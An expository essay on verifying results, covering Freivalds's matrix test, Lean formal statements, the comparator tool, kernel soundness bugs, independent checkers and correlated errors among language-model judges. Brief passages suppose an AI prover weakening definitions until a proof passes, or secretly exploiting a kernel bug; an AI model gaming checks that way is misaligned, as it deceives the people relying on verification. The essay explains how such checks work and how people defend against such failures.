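Users can check some answers without a certificate if they accept a tiny chance of error. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications by the usual method. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper way to check the result. To test whether A times B equals C:

1. Make a column r of n entries, tossing a coin to decide whether each entry is 0 or 1.
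2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept C if the two columns are the same, and reject it if they differ.

The test takes about 3n² multiplications because it never multiplies one full matrix by another. In the example below, the bottom right entry of C should be 50.

```
A =  1  2     B =  5  6     C =  19  22
     3  4          7  8          43  51
```

If r is (0, 1), multiplying by B gives (6, 8) and then multiplying by A gives (22, 50). Multiplying C by r gives (22, 51), so the test rejects C. If r is (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43) and the test misses the error. The test also misses the error if r is (0, 0) but catches it if r is (1, 1), so two of the four possible columns reveal the error.

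The test catches any wrong product at least half the time. If C is wrong, at least one of its entries, say the one in row i and column j, differs from the correct value by some amount d. Suppose every entry of r except the jth is already fixed. Changing the jth entry from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results in row i by d, so that difference cannot be zero in both cases. At least one of the two values therefore exposes the error, and the coin flip is equally likely to give either value.

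A correct product always passes, so a single failure is enough to reject C. Each round uses new coin tosses, so the chance that a wrong product passes k rounds is at most (1/2)^k, as *Symbolic Execution for Randomized Programs* (2022) notes. For 20 rounds, that is at most 1 in 1,048,576. With matrices of 10,000 rows and columns, 20 rounds take about 6 billion multiplications, while recalculating the product by the usual method takes a trillion.

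This probability is calculated, unlike the 99% that Hales's referees gave. It applies to any wrong answer, including one designed to pass, as long as whoever produced the answer could not predict the coin tosses. Casting out nines does not protect against deliberate cheating, because a cheat can easily choose a wrong number that leaves the right remainder. McConnell and colleagues analyse one remedy, which is to replace the 9 with a prime picked at random from a large range.

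Freivalds's test is useful for AI because language models spend much of their computing time multiplying matrices, often on someone else's machines. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on checking such outsourced work, uses a version in which each random entry can take p possible values instead of two, so a single round misses an error with probability at most 1/p. The test saves no work when B is a single column, because checking the product is then as much work as calculating it.

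Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a general theory of checking programs that supply only an answer. Their checker tests the program's answer to one question, and can run the program on other questions to do so. It must accept with high probability if the program is right on every question, and reject with high probability if the answer being tested is wrong. If that answer is right but the program is wrong on other questions, the checker may accept or reject.

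Blum and Kannan allowed the checker to be a complicated program and assumed it was correct. McConnell and colleagues objected and insisted on a simple checker, with the program being checked supplying any extra output the checker needs. Their rule is safer for AI output, since a complicated checker may contain as many mistakes as the program it checks.

### Answers with no known certificate

Even the claim that a plan is the best one can have a short certificate. Suppose a workshop has 10 hours of machine time and 11 hours of hand labour. A chair takes two hours of machine time and one of labour, and a table takes one hour of machine time and two of labour. A program reports that three chairs and four tables, seven items in all, is the most the workshop can make. Adding machine and labour hours together confirms the limit, because each item takes three hours and only 21 are available. Since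 the 1950s, the theory of linear programming duality has supplied certificates like this for much larger planning problems.

Not every precisely stated problem has such a convenient certificate. McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms, but they knew of no such certificate for the problem of finding the links with the smallest total weight whose removal splits a network in two. They did prove that a certificate is available whenever someone has a formal proof that the program is correct. That certificate consists of the program and the proof, and it doesn't save the user any work, because the checker has to run the program again.

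It is harder to certify that a drug is safe, because nobody can write a complete list of conditions for a checker to test. A program can confirm that a company calculated the rate of side effects correctly from its trial records, but not that the records are accurate or that the trial was large enough to reveal an unexpected danger. The claim that a plan is best can have the same problem. A certificate might show that a transport plan is the cheapest a model allows, but the model may leave out a better plan, and the people affected may disagree about what should count as a cost.

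Some researchers have proposed debate between AI systems for results that have no such certificate, although someone still has to judge who won. An AI system that recommends a drug or a plan can at least supply certificates for the calculations in its argument, so people can spend their time checking its data and assumptions.

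## Checking that the formal statement says what was claimed

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement is the one its author intended, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns. A person therefore has to compare the statement with the claim in the paper or announcement.

In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the Xena blog, set out four questions to ask about Lean code, particularly when an AI system wrote it:

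1. Does the formal statement match the claim in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Which axioms does the proof use?
4. Does a second kernel accept it too?

Answering the second question can require a powerful computer. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he told the company he couldn't vouch for it until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

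Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website used the four questions to check the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled in the newest version of Lean. Thirteen statements on the pages were stronger than what the files proved, which was the most common problem and one that no kernel could have caught. This is a small sample from one site.

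### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Buzzard's example of a wrong statement is a short definition in Lean:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", ℕ stands for the natural numbers and → means "implies". This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides are 0. Ruling out only that case would not be enough, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A correct version requires all three numbers to be positive:

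```
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → c > 0 → n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Lean compiles the false version without an error, because a false claim can still be well-formed. But nobody could prove it, so anyone who tried would get stuck and probably notice why.

A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. If a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem said n = 4 instead of n ≥ 3, it would still be true, but it would cover only a case that Fermat proved in the seventeenth century. The kernel would accept the proof, and someone could still carelessly announce it as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

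Mistakes like these are probably more common than faults in the kernel. An anonymous commenter on computer scientist Lance Fortnow's post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) got that impression from asking people who know Lean better.

### How much there is to read

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes one line. If the Riemann zeta function, ζ, is zero at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or a negative even number, then the real part of s is ½. The statement is this short because Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, already defines ζ. Human experts check what goes into Mathlib.

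Even a one-line formal statement needs careful checking. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it an arbitrary value there, about −0.977. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts how David Loeffler, who built this definition with Michael Stoll, first announced a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis that did not exclude s = 1. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the danger. If the arbitrary value had happened to be 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal statement would have been false whether or not the Riemann hypothesis is true.

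Checking the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups takes far more reading. The statement depends on Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and the file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines. According to Buzzard, about 5,600 of those lines are crucial because they contain the relevant definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacks. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in algebraic geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

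A reader covering one line a minute, eight hours a day, would need about 12 days to read the classification's definitions and three weeks to read the Hodge conjecture's. That is tedious but possible, unlike reading the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which would take 97 years. The reader would also have to know the mathematics well enough to recognise a wrong definition.

Experts could do this reading once and put the definitions in a shared library. But a wrong definition would affect every later statement that used it, so the library's reliability depends on how well its definitions are reviewed. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics but warn that a badly done one would probably do lasting damage.

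### OpenAI's October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 mathematical problems, all produced by an internal AI model. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI described the code as formalisations of "many of the proofs" and said it would add more.

Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code. For around 38 of them, about one in eight, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considered impressive, but it is not the conjecture. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard had the impression that the company published before some formalisations were complete.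 A reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the paper's main theorem.

An earlier release of ten results, in August, was easier to check. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, it listed twelve main results, with the exact name of each formal statement, the file that contains it and the axioms it uses. Anyone comparing the code with the papers knew which twelve statements to read.

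A day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. Lean's kernel would have rejected a formal proof containing the error. But when a paper's Lean code proves only a corollary, the kernel doesn't check the rest of the paper, which could contain the same kind of error.

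### The Navier–Stokes translation dispute

A Lean proof can also establish the right theorem by a different argument from the one in the paper. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The equations describe the motion of fluids such as water, and OpenAI proved that a smooth solution can "blow up", or stop being smooth, in finite time. It released a written proof and a Lean proof.

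Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, objected that the Lean proof is not a faithful translation of the written one and so does not guarantee that the written one is correct. Their example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. At x = 0 the expression is 1, but this product is −1. The model substituted the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. A user who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was correct.

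They describe two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. The first concerns a function whose derivative in a fixed direction is another function, F. The paper bounds this function and its first m derivatives using the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The Lean version uses the first m + 5, so it proves a weaker result.

Both versions break F into waves, each with a frequency k on a two-dimensional grid. Recovering the second function can multiply the size of a wave by roughly |k|, so four extra derivatives of F leave terms that shrink like 1/|k|³. The number of grid points at about distance r from the centre is proportional to r, so the sum behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite, and the paper's bound looks correct. The Lean proof uses terms that shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which requires the fifth derivative.

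The second mismatch is in a proof that two solutions must be the same. In the paper, the bound on a term involving pressure depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities, while in Lean it also depends on how sharply that difference changes from place to place. The Lean proof uses a different argument, and the two bounds are hard to compare.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not say that the written proof is wrong. The Lean code is enough for anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Once people have checked the formal statement and a kernel has accepted a proof of it, the theorem holds even if the written proof contains a mistake or does not exist.

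The mismatch matters to people who want to understand the argument or reuse part of it. A mathematician who needs the bound with m + 4 derivatives cannot cite the Lean proof for it and has to check that step in the paper. Such mismatches may become more common because, as Fortnow noticed, researchers have begun to use Lean proofs as timestamps, claiming a theorem before they write a readable account of it.

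### Can an AI system guarantee a faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also proved an impossibility result. Suppose a textbook gives a polynomial equation in n and nine other unknowns, and defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the statement makes sense only if N exists, and for some equations it doesn't, because every n has a solution.

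Finding out whether N exists may require searching through infinitely many values of n and, for each, ruling out infinitely many possible solutions. No algorithm can decide this correctly for every such equation, even with a device that solves the halting problem by determining whether any given program will ever stop. More elaborate definitions of the same kind make the problem harder, without limit.

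Lean may not reveal the mistake when N does not exist. For example, in the simpler equation x + y − n = 0, every n has the solution x = n, y = 0, so there is no N. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so a careless translation sets N to 0 and r to 1. The kernel then accepts a theorem about a number that does not exist under the textbook's definition.

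The impossibility result applies to a translator that always gives an answer and is never wrong. It does not rule out one that sometimes reports that it cannot tell. People have no known way to avoid the limit either. A translator could also add "if N exists" to the formal statement, which changes the claim slightly but shows readers the assumption. The result gives good reason not to expect a perfect translator, but it has little bearing on whether a particular translation, such as the one-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis, is correct.

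Meta's attempt to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, announced in spring 2026, is a more practical reason for caution. The company reported 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines of code. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who looked at one book in which Meta claimed in its paper to have formalised 56% of the target statements. He could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the results the project had proved in algebraic geometry were exactly those already in Mathlib. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mostly by using other AI systems.

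### Isolating and comparing the statement

Separating the statement from the proof makes the reading manageable. In a post on the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) wanted a way to reduce thousands of lines of AI-generated code to a small piece that people could check by hand, with just the theorem statement and its definitions. Ideally this piece is a single file that imports only Mathlib. In Lean's terminology it is a challenge file, with `sorry` in place of each proof.

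A tool called comparator then checks someone else's solution against the challenge. As its documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, explains, it works in four steps:

1. It compiles both files in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what their code can do to the rest of the machine.
2. It confirms that the theorem statements are the same, along with every definition they use, directly or indirectly.
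3. It confirms that the proofs use only permitted axioms.
4. It runs the solution through the kernel, and through other kernels if the user asks for this.

The second step catches tricks that a reader could miss, such as a solution that redefines a symbol so that the theorem looks the same but means something else. It can also catch unintentional differences. For example, the original proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a shorter rewriting contain identical files of statements, but they use different versions of Mathlib, and some of the underlying definitions differ.

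Whoever uses comparator must still write or read the challenge file, because the tool doesn't check whether that file is correct. They must also prepare it before compiling the solution, because malicious code in the solution could alter the challenge. The Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends comparator for all of them. Lean's developers use comparator to accept or reject solutions on Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems.

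Some challenges leave a definition for the solver to fill in, and comparator cannot tell whether the answer is useful. A challenge might ask whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false in this form:

```
def Answer : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ Answer := sorry
```

The solver should replace the first `sorry` with `True` or `False`. But if the solver defines `Answer` as `RiemannHypothesis`, the theorem becomes only that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself, which is trivial to prove. Comparator would accept this, so the documentation requires a further check of every such answer.

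### Inspecting the axioms

Buzzard's third question is easier to answer. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem, lists every axiom that the proof depends on, including those used by earlier theorems. Most ordinary Lean proofs use at most three:

- `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` picks a member from any collection that has one.
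- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, as when they treat 9 o'clock and 21 o'clock as the same position on a clock face.

If `sorryAx` appears in the list, part of the proof is missing. A name containing `_native` means that the proof relies on a calculation by compiled code, so the user has to trust Lean's compiler as well. Anything else is an axiom that someone added. Adding one can be legitimate, for example when a proof uses a published theorem that would be too hard to formalise. The result then depends on that theorem being true and on its formal version being correct. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) gives the rule of thumb that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

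In April 2025 Wang Jingting noticed that some proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, were invalid. They relied on a bug in an old version of Lean, in which a failed search for a proof step could insert `sorry` without a warning. The kernel had worked correctly, and running `#print axioms` would have revealed the `sorry`.

A longer list of axioms is not always a bad sign. When Artificial Wasteland switched to a newer version of Lean, eight theorems began to depend on the axiom `Classical.choice`, although their statements had not changed. Lean had found a different proof of a routine fact about whole numbers.

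### Testing new definitions

When a statement needs definitions that Mathlib lacks, people can test them by proving basic facts that must hold for any correct version. For example, the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements. If someone proves in Lean that the group in the definition is simple and has 7,920 elements, most mistakes in that definition become very unlikely. Reading such a test is much easier than working out what a page of code describes.

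Artificial Wasteland tested the statement of the Riemann hypothesis by removing one clause at a time and proving in Lean what changed. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not ½. Removing the exception for s = 1 gives an equivalent statement, because the arbitrary value assigned to ζ(1) isn't 0. These tests don't use the proof of the hypothesis, so people could have run them before the proof existed.

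A famous conjecture is the easiest case, because many experts know how it should be stated. In the discussion that Rute started, the mathematician Timothy Chow argued that an obscure lemma in a preprint is considerably harder to check. An average referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean version is the same claim, even if the author is honest and cooperative. The bounds in the Navier–Stokes paper are examples of the harder case.

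### Is a successful proof evidence for the definitions?

Buzzard wrote that the proof in Axiom's code is by far the strongest evidence that the classification's formal statement is correct. The proof is convincing evidence against some errors. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If the definition of the Monster mistakenly described a different group, the real Monster would be missing from the list. Unless another entry happened to cover it, the formal statement would then be false, and a sound kernel would never accept a proof of it.

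A valid proof does not rule out a list that contains too much. If someone mistakenly included the group of even rearrangements of four objects, which is not simple, the theorem would still hold because every finite simple group would still be on the list. In the worst case, an entry could be so broad that it covered every finite group, and the theorem would be trivial. Axiom's proof is 43.1 million lines long, which is some evidence against this, since a trivial statement would not need so many. That evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Cureton and colleagues explain, the AI agents started from a plan based on the published proof and might not have looked for a shortcut.

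A successful proof is therefore strong evidence that the definitions don't make the statement false, but only weak evidence that they don't make it too easy to prove. Definitions that make it too easy are the greater worry when one AI system writes both the definitions and the proof, because a system that gets stuck could weaken a definition until the proof works. People can prevent this by finalizing the challenge file before work on the proof begins. For the classification, they could also prove that every group on the list is simple and has the right number of elements. The proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture had no proof when Buzzard wrote, so its readers lacked even the limited evidence a proof would give and had to rely on simple tests and on reading the 10,000 lines.

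## Checking the checker with independent implementations

Buzzard's fourth question is whether a second kernel accepts the proof. This matters because a kernel is itself a program and can contain a soundness bug, an error that lets it accept a proof of something false. One such bug can be enough to prove anything, since every statement follows from a contradiction. If a kernel accepts a proof that 0 = 1, for example, someone can use that result to prove both the Riemann hypothesis and its negation.

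### Two ways to keep the trusted part small

Proof assistant designers use two main methods to try to prevent mistakes outside the kernel from producing false theorems.

Lean's kernel receives each proof as a piece of data called a proof object. A system like this meets the de Bruijn criterion, which requires that a small, separate program be able to check every proof. According to the blogger pqnelson, the logician Henk Barendregt named the criterion after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who created one of the first proof-checking systems.

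Lean can also export proof objects to a file, and anyone can write a program to check that file. Chris Bailey wrote the main outside checker, nanoda, in the programming language Rust, and Mario Carneiro is writing another, lean4lean, in Lean itself. In a June 2026 presentation, Lean's developers invited people to submit their own kernels to a public site, the Lean Kernel Arena, because disagreements between kernels expose bugs. The site had 36 checkers by December, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026).

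In the 1970s the British computer scientist Robin Milner found a way to avoid storing proofs. He designed a programming language, ML, in which theorems can be a special type of data that only the kernel can create. For example, one kernel function takes the theorem "A implies B" and the theorem "A" and returns the theorem "B". Other code can make theorems only by calling the kernel's functions, which it can do in any order. This design is named after Milner's proof assistant, LCF. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture used two systems with this design, Isabelle and HOL Light.

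An LCF system can throw away each step once the kernel has performed it, which saves a great deal of memory but leaves outsiders with no proof to examine. Anyone who doubts the kernel has to make the system record its steps or redo the work in another system.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Lean's kernel had a good record until 2026. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* notes that nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, May 2026) describes using AI systems to write proofs about cryptographic software, and states that because the kernel checks every proof, "AI output cannot compromise soundness".

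On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool the developers recommend for untrusted proofs.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar's Lean code contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it.

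On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, describes what went wrong. Lean's kernel left part of a certain kind of data type definition unchecked. nanoda checked that part, but failed to confirm the name of a type in a different kind of expression. The two bugs were unrelated, and the false proof got past both programs only because each had a bug.

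De Moura called the kernel bug a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic, and his team had a fix ready an hour after the report. Lean's front end, which processes what authors type, made the check that the kernel lacked. Some people therefore proposed restricting what other code could send to the kernel. De Moura rejected this because anyone submitting a malicious proof can bypass the front end, so the kernel has to make every check itself.

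nanoda's bug had been public for about a week. Jeremy Chen had reported it, and a corrected version was available before anyone reported the bug in Lean. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that models had simply become strong enough to find such bugs. De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both checkers up to date.

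lean4lean would have been no help. Carneiro had ported its handling of these definitions from the official kernel, and it had the same bug. Writing a checker in another language gives little protection against a mistake in the design if the programmer copies that design.

Gopinathan found the contradiction within three days, but a disproof of a famous conjecture attracts experts who expect it to be wrong. A false lemma deep inside millions of lines of AI-written code would not get that attention.

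### Paulson's objection

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, responded to the Collatz case on 30 July. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he wrote that he knew of no independent checker that had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing proof objects to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when your car breaks down that the spare doesn't work either.

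Two days later, however, de Moura reported some evidence in favour of using a second checker. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel. He found several, de Moura's team fixed them, and nanoda had caught all of them. A second checker can therefore stop false proofs that the kernel would accept. But Selsam's system was looking for mistakes in the kernel, so the results don't show how nanoda would have done if the system had tried to fool both programs at once.

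Paulson also argued that Lean's kernel does too much. In Isabelle and HOL Light, the kernel assumes a few basic principles, and developers build data types and recursive functions from them. That work is tedious, but a mistake in it cannot cause a contradiction. Lean's kernel handles many data type definitions directly, and the July bug was in that part of the kernel. Paulson said some of the soundness bugs in Rocq came from similar features. He acknowledged people had found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and he recommended HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

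His stronger point is about the size of the kernel, and Lean's developers have started to simplify theirs. His point about second checkers was fair when he made it, but it now needs qualification.

### Checkers with a proof that they are sound

After the kernel bugs came to light, Breitner asked Claude on 30 July to modify nanoda so that it would justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system. After a few weeks, the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. Breitner dropped the idea and turned to a checker that needs only one proof, which covers everything the checker will ever accept.

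This checker is con-leche, which volunteers later used to check the Riemann hypothesis proof. Claude wrote both the program and the proof that it is sound, under Breitner's close supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, following earlier work by Carneiro.

A model interprets each Lean type as a set and each object of that type as a member of the set. Lean treats a proposition as a type, and a proof of it as an object of that type. A false proposition corresponds to the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of a contradiction, that proof would have to be a member of the empty set, which has no members. The soundness proof shows that con-leche can never accept such a proof, even when the input is designed to fool the checker.

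con-leche is fast enough for everyday use. It executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking Mathlib, and takes about 100 seconds with eight threads. But its soundness proof covers the checking algorithm, while the computer runs machine code produced by Lean's compiler. A fault in the compiler could still make con-leche accept a false proof.

To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust version called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows the same algorithm. To go unnoticed, a compiler fault would now have to affect both versions in the same way, which de Moura considers very unlikely.

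Since October 2026, Lean has come with four proof checkers besides its own kernel: con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs all five on a proof. It also runs a copy of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption, which might otherwise produce a wrong answer.

### Is this circular?

An AI system wrote the proof that con-leche is sound. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, but the same kernel had accepted a contradiction in July. The apparent circularity is a smaller problem than it seems.

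The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, so AI authorship matters only if the kernel has a fault that the author could exploit. A kernel bug would invalidate the con-leche proof only if the proof depended on it. The bugs that de Moura described in August affected only specially written code, so an ordinary proof is unlikely to depend on one by accident. To exploit one on purpose, Claude would have had to find an unknown bug and hide its use from Breitner. Anyone who suspects this can run the proof through nanoda, which Bailey wrote separately. Running con-leche on its own soundness proof would be much less useful, because an unsound checker might well accept it.

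People must also read the soundness theorem, since a valid proof of a statement that is too weak would not protect them. They need to check only that one statement, and the protection applies to every proof that con-leche later examines.

Someone who uses these checkers still has to trust several things:

- The axioms of set theory must not contradict one another. Gödel proved that a consistent system as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency, so any soundness proof written in Lean has to assume something of this kind.
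- The compilers and supporting code must work, including the code that handles very large numbers.
- The processor, memory and operating system must work too. Repeating the check on a different kind of machine helps with this.
- The exported file must contain the theorem that the user read.

Mathematicians have studied the first assumption closely. They usually work in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Lean's logic is known to be consistent exactly when ZFC is consistent with the existence of infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean and this extended version of ZFC also prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A contradiction in the extended theory would be one of the most surprising discoveries in mathematics,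 and it would affect much more than Lean.

Faults in ordinary software are far more likely. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying the check marks that normally indicate a correct proof next to a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The security company found the fault in a basic text-handling function, outside the kernel, while testing an AI code reviewer. An editor's check marks are therefore weaker evidence than a separate check of the exported proof.

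### How much a second check adds

Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept 1% of false results. Out of a million false results, each accepts 10,000. If their failures are independent, the second checker accepts 1% of the 10,000 that the first missed, so 100 pass both, and adding the second checker cuts the number of missed errors by a factor of 100. If a fifth of the first checker's misses also get past the second, 2,000 pass both, and the number falls only by a factor of 5.

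Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula. If the checkers miss a share p and a share q of false results, and r is the correlation between their misses, then:

```
share that passes both = pq + r × √( p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) )
```

With p and q both 0.01 and r equal to 0.2, this is 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.0099, or about 0.0021, and almost all of it comes from the correlation. Even a correlation of 0.01 would roughly double the share that passes both compared with no correlation, so a slight tendency to fail together matters more when the individual checkers are better.

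Engineers have long relied on this kind of redundancy. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system compares the outputs or takes a majority vote. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish railways used two programs for signalling and turned the lights red when the results differed.

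In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

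Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on only about 127 inputs.

Some pairs were far worse than this average. In a million tests, version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from California, failed 936 times. If the failures had been independent, both versions would have failed on the same input about 0.3 times. Instead, version 20 failed on all 323 inputs that version 8 got wrong.

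About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. One was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can test this by measuring the angle at one point, which is 0 degrees if the other two are on the same side of it and 180 degrees if they are on opposite sides. More than one student forgot one of these cases. The students had not copied from one another, but they found the same parts of the problem difficult.

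### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from five suppliers. They generated 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the initial tests. Of these, 27 never failed in a million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

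The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points, when the task required the smallest circle that contains them. If the points are nearly in a line, the circle through them can be enormous, while the smallest circle containing them is only as wide as the distance between the outer two. Many programs made this mistake, in all three languages and from different companies' agents. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

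Adding a second and third version still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three programs and took each group's majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the highest number fell from 10,469 to 419. Voting removed most of the unusual mistakes but could not correct an error that most of the group had made.

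In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. A majority vote among five programs raised the average success rate from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the instructions.

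These figures do not give a failure rate for Lean kernels. Kernel developers implement the same precise logic and can compare their programs on millions of existing proofs, and nobody has measured how often the kernels fail together. But the experiments make it unreasonable to multiply small error rates just because different people or AI systems wrote the programs.

### Shared errors among language models

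Many results cannot be checked by a proof kernel, and people often ask one language model to check another's work. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time.

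Random choice is too low a baseline for shared mistakes, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But a shared mistake misleads anyone who takes agreement as a sign of correctness, whatever its cause. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. A model used as a judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones.

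Adding more judges helps only a little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

```
9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18
```

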